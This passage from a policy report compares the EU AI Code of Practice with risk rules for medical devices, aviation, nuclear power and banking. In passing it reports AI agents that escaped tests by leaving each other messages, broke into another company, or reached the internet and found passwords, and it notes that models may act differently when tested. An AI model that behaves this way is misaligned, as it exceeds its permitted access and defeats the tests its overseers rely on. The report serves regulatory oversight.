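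The lack of information about escalation is harder to fix with a common format. A company may report that it found a risk acceptable in June without revealing that a tester raised an alarm in May, who heard about it, or why they were not persuaded. OpenAI's experience with the alarm of 27 June suggests that such details can matter more than the test result.

GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological weapons, clearer processes for escalation, and specified responses for each capability threshold. Specifying responses conflicts with the recent approach of Anthropic, which found specific lists of safeguards for future models too rigid and now prefers to require a strong argument for safety. A sensible compromise would be to specify a minimum response for each threshold and let the company argue for anything beyond it. Companies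 can't carry out all the recommendations alone, because some need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

### What only unredacted reports can show

Public documents are good evidence of what companies promise and how those promises change, but much weaker evidence of what happens inside the companies. The AI Office can fill many of these gaps with the reports it receives and the records it can request.

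| Sign of improvement | What the public can see | What the AI Office can also check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Incidents and warnings that a company discloses | When staff first noticed a problem and what they did next |
| Better tests | Summaries of results | Samples of inputs and outputs, and details of how the company ran the tests |
| Departures repaired | Departures that a company admits | Records of whether it followed its Framework and completed the repair |
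| Stable limits | Changes to public policies | Changes to the tiers and safety margins that it actually applies |

Outside reviewers with access to redacted passages can narrow the difference. Anthropic's policy requires it to send some Risk Reports to reviewers with no financial interest in the company. These reviewers publish their view of whether the redactions were justified and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report. But in February, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require such a review.

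Even an unredacted report may present a value judgement as if it were a technical detail. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But a model that completed 30 of 100 tasks, refused 40 and failed 30 would score 70% under OpenAI's rule and 30% if refusals counted as failures.

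OpenAI disclosed its rule but did not have to present it as a choice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, and require each company to state and justify its decisions. The Office could then compare those decisions without prescribing which rule to use. Otherwise, even with complete reports on two models, it could mistake a difference in how they were scored for evidence that one is more dangerous.

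## Comparison with risk management standards in other industries

Most of the Code's steps resemble those that medical equipment makers, airlines and banks use to manage risk. The main differences are who decides how much risk is acceptable, who must approve a change, and how quickly a company finds out that its estimates were wrong.

### ISO 31000 and plan-do-check-act

ISO 31000 is a standard for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) publishes it as guidelines, so a company can't get a certificate for following it. ISO confirmed the current second edition in 2023 and is working on a third, which has reached the committee-draft stage.

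Plan-do-check-act is an older and simpler idea from quality control. An organisation plans what it wants to achieve, does it, checks the results against the plan, and acts on the difference before it plans again.

| ISO 31000 | Plan-do-check-act | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, context and criteria | Plan | The Framework, with its risk tiers and acceptance criteria |
| Risk identification | Plan | List of systemic risks and risk scenarios |
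| Risk analysis | Plan | Outside information, model evaluations, risk model and estimate |
| Risk evaluation | Plan | Acceptance decision, with a safety margin |
| Risk treatment | Do | Safety and security mitigations |
| Monitoring and review | Check and act | Trigger points, post-market monitoring, incident investigations and the yearly Framework assessment |
| Recording and reporting | All stages | Model Reports, incident reports and internal records |
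| Communication and consultation | All stages | External evaluators and exchanges with the AI Office |

The steps match closely, but "risk" has a different meaning in each document. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. In the hospital example, hospitals and their patients bear nearly all the harm that the model adds. A company that cared only about its profits could follow ISO 31000 faithfully, record the attacks as a modest risk to its reputation, and release the model. Under the AI Act, harm to other people counts whether or not it affects the company.

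ISO 31000 also has no equivalent of the safety margin, although it notes under its definition of a control that controls may not always have the intended effect. It lets organisations choose their own criteria without justifying them to a regulator.

### Standards written for AI

Several later documents adapt this general cycle to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO (2023) describes as the first management system standard for AI, applies plan-do-check-act to an organisation's policies, objectives and responsibilities. Unlike ISO 31000, it can be used for certification. But it covers how an organisation manages AI in general rather than the details of specific applications, so a certificate is weak evidence that any particular model is safe. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions a poor match for the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk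 systems, and has asked for a new European standard instead.

ISO/IEC 23894 is closer to ISO 31000. According to iTeh's summary of the European edition, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), it keeps the same steps and relates them to the stages of an AI system's life cycle. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists the sources of risk the standard covers, such as the level of automation, a lack of transparency and hardware problems. This list is useful to a bank that buys a credit-scoring system, but it would help much less with a model that can find unknown software flaws, because the danger there comes from the model working well.

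In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in 2023. Irigoyen and colleagues summarise its four functions as governing the whole process, mapping the context, measuring the risks and managing them. The framework is under revision, partly because the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The request to remove misinformation matters for the comparison with the EU because the Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation.

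The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues turns NIST's general functions into instructions for developers of general-purpose models. Under the profile, developers should set limits on tolerable risk and repeat all the high-priority steps whenever they decide whether to continue with a major stage of development. The profile also assigns each task to whoever in the value chain has substantially more information or ability to do it. By that rule, the provider in the hospital example should test whether its model can write attack programs, and the hospitals should test whether their staff would notice an intruder.

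A second Berkeley profile, published in February 2026, covers AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile is based on the premise that methods centred on the model alone can't adequately address systems that make independent decisions and pursue their own goals.

None of these documents gives a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised European standard, and the standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. In October 2025 the European standards bodies adopted exceptional measures to have these standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy,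 and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November.

Article 40 of the AI Act lets the Commission request standards for general-purpose models too, but the Commission has chosen to test the Code first. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The delay is frustrating for companies but probably sensible. If European bodies had drafted a standard in early 2025, it would not have covered agents that leave each other messages to escape a test.

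### Medical devices

The standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, resembles the Code more closely than any of the general standards does. ISO published the current third edition (ISO, 2019) in December 2019 and confirmed it in 2025. The standard covers a device from conception to disposal and defines risk much as the AI Act does.

The manufacturer starts from a hazard, such as a software fault, and works out how it could lead to a hazardous situation and then to harm. Suppose a firm makes an insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and sets the dose itself, and wants to add a wireless link so that patients can send commands from a phone. One new hazardous situation is that the pump receives the same command twice and delivers a double dose. The firm expects this to happen once in every 10,000 days of use, and expects one double dose in 50 to cause serious harm. With 10,000 patients using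 the pump daily, it would expect about 365 double doses and seven serious injuries a year.

Under EU device law, the firm must first try to design out such a risk, then add protection such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings. Here it could number every command so that the pump ignores repeats. If this catches 99% of repeats, the expected injuries fall to about one every 14 years. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires the firm to tell users about the remaining risk.

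ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, senior management must set a policy for the firm's criteria, based on the applicable regulations and international standards. The objection that AI companies set their own limits therefore applies to device makers too, although device makers have less freedom. According to ISO, they must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and weigh any remaining risk against the expected clinical benefit. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an outside body also checks the result.

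Weighing benefits against risks is easier for an insulin pump than for a general-purpose AI model. The patient who might get a double dose also benefits from the pump, and can refuse it. If a hospital cancels a patient's operation after a cyberattack aided by a model, that patient never agreed to the risk and may not use AI at all.

ISO 14971 ends with production and post-production activities, in which the firm learns from actual use of the device. SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019* divides these activities into collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, adds that the firm may have to act when the state of the art changes, and that the action may concern its risk management process as well as the device. The Code's rules for updating Model Reports and Frameworks use the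 same approach.

Pumps produce useful data quickly. The firm expects its check to miss between three and four double doses a year. If the firm finds 40 in the pump logs, it will know within months that the check is about ten times worse than it assumed, perhaps before anyone is seriously hurt.

The 2017 medical device regulation gives manufacturers two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The Code uses the same three periods and adds a fourth for cybersecurity breaches. The details for devices may change, because the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules in December 2025.

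### One change, two ways of approving it

On 15 September 2027 in the worked timeline, the AI company starts letting its model run programs on remote computers. Like the pump's new wireless link, this change gives an existing product a new way to act on the world.

A pump that measures glucose and adjusts the dose automatically belongs to class III, the highest of four risk classes in EU law. Manufacturers of class III devices must involve a notified body, which the Council of the EU describes as an independent third-party assessor. The notified body must approve any change that could affect the safety or performance of an approved device. The regulation, as quoted by the Johner Institute, also requires a new device identifier for certain software changes, including new algorithms and new channels for interoperability.

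| | Wireless link for the pump | New tools for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The manufacturer | The company, with external evaluators for each systemic risk unless an exception applies |
| Who sets the limit | The manufacturer's senior management, within device law | The company, in its Framework |
| Who must approve the change before release | The company and a notified body | The company |
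| What happens if the outsider disagrees | The manufacturer can't release the change | The company can release it, but must report the evaluator's findings |
| When the file reaches the outside reviewer | Before release | By 21 September, up to six days after release |
| Who can intervene later | National authorities, or the notified body by suspending its certificate | The AI Office, through the Commission's powers |

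The notified body can therefore veto a manufacturer's change, whereas nobody outside the AI company can veto a change to its model. But approval can take months, during which patients go without an improvement, and the manufacturer pays the notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as Anthropic's contract with Accenture. The AI Office also could not practically approve every material change to every model, but it could approve those that move a model into a higher risk tier. If 12 companies each moved a model up a tier twice a year, examining the 24 changes at 100 person-days each would take about 11 people working full time, more than a quarter of the Office's current safety staff. The AI Act doesn't currently give the Office this power, so legislators would have to create it.

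### Aviation

Aviation regulators assess separately whether an aircraft's design is safe enough and whether the organisations that build, fly and maintain it manage their risks properly.

The second question is the subject of Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, first adopted this annex in 2013. It requires countries to make airlines, airports, manufacturers and others run a safety management system, which has four parts:

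- a safety policy, with named people who are accountable for it;
- safety risk management, which means finding hazards and reducing their risks;
- safety assurance, which means checking whether the measures work and managing changes;
- safety promotion, through training and communication.

Each country must also run its own safety programme and decide what level of safety performance it will accept. The Code's Commitment 8 partly overlaps with the first and last parts, but leaves the company to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

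Aviation regulators require that any failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft be "extremely improbable", which European and American regulators interpret in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour. They also require that no single fault be able to cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault.

Regulators derived the number from experience. Older airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in ten million flight hours. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures. Dividing the limit equally among them allows each to occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

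The figure applies to each type of failure rather than to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year, or three million hours in total. If catastrophic failures occurred exactly at the limit, any one type would cause an accident about once in 333 years, but 100 different types would together cause one roughly every three years. In practice, most failures are much rarer than the limit allows.

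Engineers can't fly a prototype aircraft for a billion hours, so they calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of the parts. They generally don't assign a probability to software errors, because a program doesn't wear out at a measurable rate. Instead, the more severe the consequences of an error, the more rigorous the development and testing must be. So although aviation has a well-known numerical limit, software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI model, has no numerical limit of its own.

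The aviation industry learns from small events as well as accidents. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and certain others must report listed safety events within 72 hours, including many that hurt nobody. Their employers must not punish them for honest mistakes they report, though this protection excludes wilful misconduct and extreme disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which could fine them or suspend their licences.

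### Nuclear power

Reactor operators use probabilistic safety assessment to estimate how likely accidents are, because they can't wait for accidents to find out. Analysts list events that could start an accident, follow what happens if each safety system works or fails, and add up the likelihoods of all the paths that end in damage to the reactor core. Further stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and what harm it would do.

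Suppose a nuclear plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails one time in 50, and if both fail, the operators have a nine in ten chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the failures are independent, this path leads to core damage once in 500,000 years (1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10).

A flood could also cut off the grid and disable both generators. If such a flood happened once in 1,000 years and the operators restored power in time in only half of those cases, this path would lead to core damage once in 2,000 years, making it 250 times more likely than the first. An analyst who left floods off the list would miss most of the risk, even if the calculation for the first path was correct. A tsunami did much the same at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, disabling most of its emergency generators.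 The two AI safeguards in the hospital example have the same weakness, since one disguise can get past both the refusals and the filters.

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended a core damage frequency below about one in 10,000 per year for each existing reactor, and one in 100,000 for new ones. It also recommended that large releases of radioactive material be about ten times rarer than core damage. Many national regulators use similar figures, usually as targets rather than strict legal limits.

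Nuclear power's accident record is somewhat worse than the target for existing reactors. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or severely damaged five cores. That is one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 or so if Fukushima's three cores count as a single accident. Some of those reactors were old designs, so the figure doesn't apply to a modern plant, but it is still a reason to treat a calculated probability as one piece of evidence among several.

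The numbers can also be useful without being exact. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses risk models to study near misses. After an event, analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. If a plant lost grid power and one of its two generators, the chance of core damage would be one in 500 (1/50 × 1/10), using the figures in the example above. Analysts can then rank events that caused no damage by how close they came to disaster.

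EU law requires operators to reassess the safety of each nuclear installation at least every ten years. In these periodic safety reviews, the operator compares the plant with current standards, not just those in force when it was designed, and looks for reasonable improvements.

### Banking

Banks use statistical models to estimate how many borrowers will default and how much money the banks could lose on their investments. These models have little in common with language models, but banks know a great deal about what happens when people trust a model's output too much.

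In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance on how banks should manage the risks of using quantitative models. It said that people who did not develop a model and have no stake in its approval should validate it. They should examine whether its theory makes sense, whether it still works as conditions change, and how its predictions compare with what happened. The guidance called this "effective challenge" and said it required reviewers with enough expertise and standing in the bank to make others listen.

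In the EU, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own credit-risk models to calculate how much capital it must hold, and to make material changes to those models. Unlike the Code, the EU's 2014 rules defined "material" partly by numbers. For example, a change counted as material if it reduced the risk-weighted amounts the model covered by at least 15%. Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for measurable triggers would bring a similar rule to AI.

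Capital is a bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For banks that use their own models, the Basel Committee's international rules are intended to ensure that capital covers a year's credit losses in 99.9% of cases. Banking therefore also has a numerical standard, but it is meant to keep banks from failing rather than to prevent every loss.

Stress tests show whether the capital would be enough in a crisis. Every two years, the European Banking Authority gives large banks the same severe scenario, typically with a recession, higher unemployment and falling property prices. A bank that starts with EUR 12 billion of capital and loses EUR 5 billion in the scenario would fall EUR 1 billion short of a EUR 8 billion minimum. Supervisors use such results when they judge how much capital a bank needs, and they can demand more than the general minimum from a bank whose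 risks or controls worry them.

Since 1996, the Basel rules have also tied a bank's safety margin to how often its trading losses exceed its own estimates. A bank estimates a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in 100, or two or three times in a trading year of 250 days. Under the original rules, it set its margin by multiplying its risk estimate by at least three. However sophisticated the bank's model was, the multiplier rose if losses exceeded the daily estimate five or more times in a year, and it reached four at ten times.

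### Where the comparison fails

An insulin pump has one use, so its manufacturer can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. This is harder for general-purpose models because a provider may sell the same product to schoolchildren, programmers and, without knowing it, criminals. Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI standards with those of established sectors and treated general-purpose AI as a separate problem. It also pointed out that precise standards are hard to write for discrimination, loss of privacy and other non-physical harms, and most older safety standards deal with physical injury.

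There is also very little data on failures. Suppose a model has been on the market for six months without a catastrophic incident. If such incidents happen independently at a constant rate, a true rate of six a year would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. Six months without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out even a very high risk. A pump maker with 10,000 patients gets more than 1.8 million patient-days of use in the same period. AI companies also have enormous amounts of usage data, but most of it is harmless conversations, with few examples of the rare events that matter most.

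Attackers deliberately look for a model's weakest point, which makes attacks different from mechanical failures such as a broken valve in a plant. Once someone publishes a way to defeat a model's filters, every attacker can use it, so the company's estimate of how much harm the filters prevent can become wrong that same day. The estimate can also be wrong if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, which no aircraft component does.

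The nuclear industry treats attacks differently from accidents. The state describes a group of attackers, including their number, weapons and possible help from insiders, and the plant must be able to withstand them. Regulators generally don't ask operators to calculate the probability of sabotage. This "design basis threat" is close to the Security Goal in the Code, except that the AI company itself decides whether to add hostile states to the minimum list. The nuclear approach suggests that AI companies should put less effort into estimating how often attackers will try and more into showing which attackers their safeguards can stop.

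Another problem is how quickly AI models can be replaced. An aircraft type can stay in service for decades, so lessons from one accident protect passengers for many years. A company that releases a model every five months would release 24 models in the ten years between two reviews of a reactor. By the time investigators understand why one model failed, its users may have moved to another with different faults.

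Nor does anyone outside the companies set a general limit on how much risk a model may create:

| Industry | Numerical limit or target | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | No general number; residual risk weighed against benefit | The manufacturer, within device law |
| Large aircraft | About one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | Aviation regulators |
| Nuclear power | Core damage below about one in 10,000 a year for existing reactors, one in 100,000 for new ones | International advisers and national regulators |
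| Banking | Capital to cover a year's credit losses in 99.9% of cases | The Basel Committee and legislators |
| General-purpose AI models | None | Each company |

Aviation regulators could base their safety targets on an accident rate that passengers already tolerated. AI has no comparable record of catastrophic harm, and people disagree about whether the harm to avoid is a closed hospital, an epidemic or the loss of human control. Copying a number from another industry would be a mistake, because a rate such as aviation's "one in a billion" per flight hour has no meaning when applied per conversation or per model.

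Regulators got the number by dividing a total for all causes, and that method is more useful than the number itself. Suppose the EU decided to accept a total of EUR 600 million a year in added harm from cyberattacks that use the leading models. If 12 companies had three models each, an equal share would be about EUR 17 million per model, far below the EUR 60 million ceiling in the hospital example. Equal shares might be unfair to companies with more users, but any division would stop each company from treating its own contribution as the only one.

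### Practices that transfer

The analogy with other industries fails mostly for calculations. It holds up much better for practices that depend on who reviews whom, and the Code already includes several borrowed from those industries, such as a division of responsibilities similar to the "three lines" model. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk. For incident reporting and the sharing of security information, the range was 70% to 91%. These figures reflect opinions rather than measured effects, but these practices are routine in the older industries.

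Banking's practice of independent validation applies here almost unchanged, because the company's formula for estimating harm from cyberattacks is what a banker would call a model. Somebody who didn't build it should ask where the figure of 200 criminal groups comes from and why the scenario assumes one account per criminal. Asking the second question might have led the company to test its filter against attacks spread over several accounts before criminals tried them. The Code assigns validation to the executive responsible for support and monitoring, but the same executive may also conduct the risk assessment, whereas a bank would separate the two tasks.

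The Basel rule for past forecasting errors would need more adaptation. A company can't wait for 250 cyberattacks to find out whether its estimates are right, but it could forecast frequent events, such as the share of its testers' attacks that will get past the filters next month. If it predicts 5% in each of 12 months and the actual share exceeds 10% in eight of them, it has good evidence that it is overconfident. The AI Office could publish in advance how much the safety margin must then grow, so that it doesn't have to persuade the company after each failure.

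Nuclear precursor analysis would help companies weigh near misses, which the Code treats as less important than accidents. In the hospital example, a group that has found a flaw and written an attack program has a 20% chance of getting through before the defenders react. If security staff stop such a group, the company could count this as a fifth of an incident. Five such near misses in a quarter would then be about as alarming as one successful attack, even though no hospital had closed. The company could also rank its own testing accidents by how close they came to disaster. An agent that reached the internet but did nothing there would rank below one that also found working passwords for another company.

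Protecting people who report, as aviation does, would make it easier to learn about such events. An engineer who wrongly advised that a test could continue might hesitate to report the mistake if doing so could get them fired. The protection should cover individual employees but not the company, because a company that could avoid fines by reporting every problem would have less reason to fix them.

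The Code could also adopt nuclear power's practice of reviewing old approvals against current standards. A model released before July 2025 can still serve as a safe reference model even if it never had a full assessment. The AI Office could require providers to reassess any reference model after a year, using the best tests then available. Nuclear power's ten-year review interval would be far too long for these models.

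Some regulators also station their own staff at the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at power plants, and supervisors commonly work on the premises of large banks. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. But placing two inspectors at each of 12 companies would take 24 people, more than half of the AI Office's current safety staff, so the Office would have to start with the two or three companies whose models are most dangerous.

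A common stress test would be cheaper, could begin sooner, and would make companies' results easier to compare. GovAI found such comparisons difficult for biological risk. The AI Office could give every signatory the same scenario, for example five criminals with ordinary programming skills, ten accounts, EUR 10,000 and one month to break into a simulated hospital network. Each company would report how far the attackers got with its model, with and without its safeguards. The Office would have to keep some details secret until the test and change them every time, or companies would train their models and filters on the scenario. Banks are similarly tempted to prepare for the test instead of the crisis, so supervisors write a new scenario for each round.

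## Whether required risk processes reduce harm

The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not prescribe a technology, such as a specific filter, or a measurable result, such as a limit on the number of cyberattacks their models may contribute to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this kind of law, which makes firms plan how to control their own risks, "management-based regulation". Food processors, chemical plants and many other businesses have had to plan this way since the 1990s or earlier, so there is some evidence on whether doing so reduces harm.

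### When such a law should work

Coglianese and Lazer argue that mandatory planning makes most sense when the regulator can't cheaply measure the harm firms cause and the firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to suit them all.

AI models clearly meet the first condition when the harm is a catastrophe, since a regulator would learn nothing from a legal limit on epidemics until it was too late. But the AI Office could measure some intermediate results, such as the share of attacks that get past a filter. The US Department of Agriculture similarly requires meat processors to plan for food safety and also sets limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*.

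The second condition holds only in part. About a dozen AI companies with broadly similar technology are much more alike than the 25,000 facilities under US rules on chemical accidents, but they change much faster, so a technical rule could be out of date within a year. Having so few companies also makes it easier to approve their plans in advance, which Coglianese and Lazer find practical only when the regulator has enough staff for the number of sites. Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources, did not.

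They also assume that firms understand their own risks better than the regulator does. A juice maker, for example, knows where dirt can get into its machines. An AI provider surely knows more about its model than the AI Office does, but OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would build a message board and break into another company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Mandatory planning may therefore be better than the alternatives for AI and still not work very well.

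Even a company that understands a risk may not pay to reduce it. Suppose the company in the hospital example finds that it needs a safeguard costing EUR 20 million more than the company would gain. If it sees a 1% chance of a EUR 1.2 billion fine, the maximum for a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the expected fine is EUR 12 million, so doing nothing is cheaper. If the chance rises to 5%, the expected fine is EUR 60 million and the safeguard becomes cheaper. Actual fines would usually be lower than the maximum, but the company also has to consider its reputation and its access to the EU market.

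A regulator that requires firms to carry out their plans, but doesn't require them to plan, can discourage planning. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm that searches has a 10% chance of finding a way to save $1 million and a 10% chance of finding a measure that the regulator would force it to take at a cost of $2 million. On average, the firm loses $100,000 by searching, before counting the cost of the search itself. The law therefore has to require the search too, as the Code does, and the regulator has to be able to tell a serious search from a superficial one.

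### Pollution, food and workplace injuries

The best evidence comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants and compared those under these laws with the others. Plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

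Massachusetts reported that its firms' use of toxic chemicals fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, and toxic emissions by 87%, but these declines must be compared with results in other states. Many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The Massachusetts law did not oblige firms to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had completed at least some of the projects they had identified. Many of these projects probably saved money, which won't be true of most safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

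An important limitation of Bennear's study is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Counts of reported AI incidents have the same limitation.

Food safety plans also seem to help, but their effect is harder to isolate. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, studied a US rule that made juice producers identify hazards and control them at critical points. Using data from 1998 to 2008, they compared the change in juice-related illnesses with the change in a comparison group, and estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year. But the rule also required producers to reduce the most resistant germs 100,000-fold, as Just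 Food reported, and this measurable target may account for much of the reduction in illness.

After similar planning rules for meat took effect, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. This is only a before-and-after comparison. When officials reviewed 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations at 44, and the hazard analysis was incomplete at 42 of those plants. Either incomplete plans still helped or something else caused much of the improvement.

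California has required employers to have an injury prevention programme since 1991. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that firms' injury rates fell by more than 20% in the two years after inspectors cited them for failing to train workers, fix hazards or investigate injuries, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* But inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they cited only the lack of a proper written programme, for which the average penalty was $150. The researchers thought the programme had a limited impact mainly because inspectors often checked only the document.

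A 20% fall in injuries means about one fewer injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees, according to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries*. Some of the fall may not be due to the inspections, since a firm inspected after an unusually bad year will often improve anyway. RAND also found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths had fallen.

According to *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014), the US workplace safety agency has claimed larger effects, with injuries falling by 15% to 35% at employers that adopt such programmes. If those employers adopted the programmes voluntarily, they may have been unusually committed to safety, so their results are weaker evidence about firms that the law requires to adopt them.

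The effect of mandatory safety management on accidents is especially hard to measure in aviation because fatal airline accidents are rare, aircraft and training have improved at the same time, and international rules leave few comparable airlines without such a system. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a 2018 study of pipelines and offshore drilling, concluded that systematic research on which type of regulation works where is lacking. It also noted that effects on catastrophic risk can be hard to discern. Another chapter of the study, *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, explains that preventing common injuries on an oil platform may do little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, an AI company could greatly reduce everyday errors without making a catastrophe less likely.

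### Two processes that failed

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and touched an exposed part of a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that judged a fire in that area improbable.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the result without examining it properly, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

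Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The rule against catastrophic single faults did not prevent this, because Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

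During development, Boeing had also increased the amount MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. An international panel later found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard to see what the system could do. The severity analysis, the reassessment after the design change and the outside check all failed.

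Monitoring did not prevent the second Boeing 737 MAX crash either. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. An AI company could make similar mistakes by relying on an old risk assessment after giving a model powerful new tools, or by keeping the model on the market after an incident while it works on a fix.

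### Can paperwork make people less careful?

Critics of mandatory planning can cite the Nimrod as evidence that written processes displace real caution. Experts who write a long safety document have less time to look for dangers, and managers who receive it may stop asking questions. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, favour this kind of regulation for AI but warn that firms may produce plans only as a formality.

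Defenders of required risk processes reply that a regulator can't inspect caution directly, but it can inspect a plan, check whether the plan makes sense, and compare it with what the company did. The Nimrod safety case listed its unresolved hazards, so a careful reader could have seen that the work was unfinished. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and more focused, and renaming them "risk cases".

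The reply is stronger, but only if someone checks what providers do as well as what they write. California's experience suggests that inspectors achieve little by reading the written programme alone. The AI Office should therefore spend much of its time checking test logs and alarms and interviewing staff, and should not demand longer Model Reports unless it will use the extra information.

### What the alternatives demand of a regulator

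Other proposals for advanced AI would replace or supplement mandatory planning with licences, fixed technical rules or liability for damage. Each requires the authorities to know something different:

| Approach | What the authorities must know | When they must know it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk process | Whether the company's analysis is sound and the company acts on it | Throughout the model's life |
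| Licensing | Whether a planned training run or release is safe enough | Before it begins |
| Fixed technical rules | Which measure works for every model covered | Before the rule takes effect, and again whenever the technology changes |
| Liability | Who caused the harm, how large it was and, under negligence law, whether the company took reasonable care | After the harm |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how licensing could develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Requiring approval would stop a company from going ahead despite the objections of everyone outside it. But the regulator would have to judge a model before it exists, largely from the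 company's own forecast. If the regulator read that forecast as uncritically as the ministry read the Nimrod safety case, a licence would add little safety.

Coglianese and Crum reject fixed rules as the main approach because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Their argument is weaker for the few models covered here. They also accept specific rules for well-understood problems. One such rule could require companies to run dangerous cyber tests only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. That rule would probably have prevented several of the 2026 break-ins, and an inspector could check compliance without understanding how the model works.

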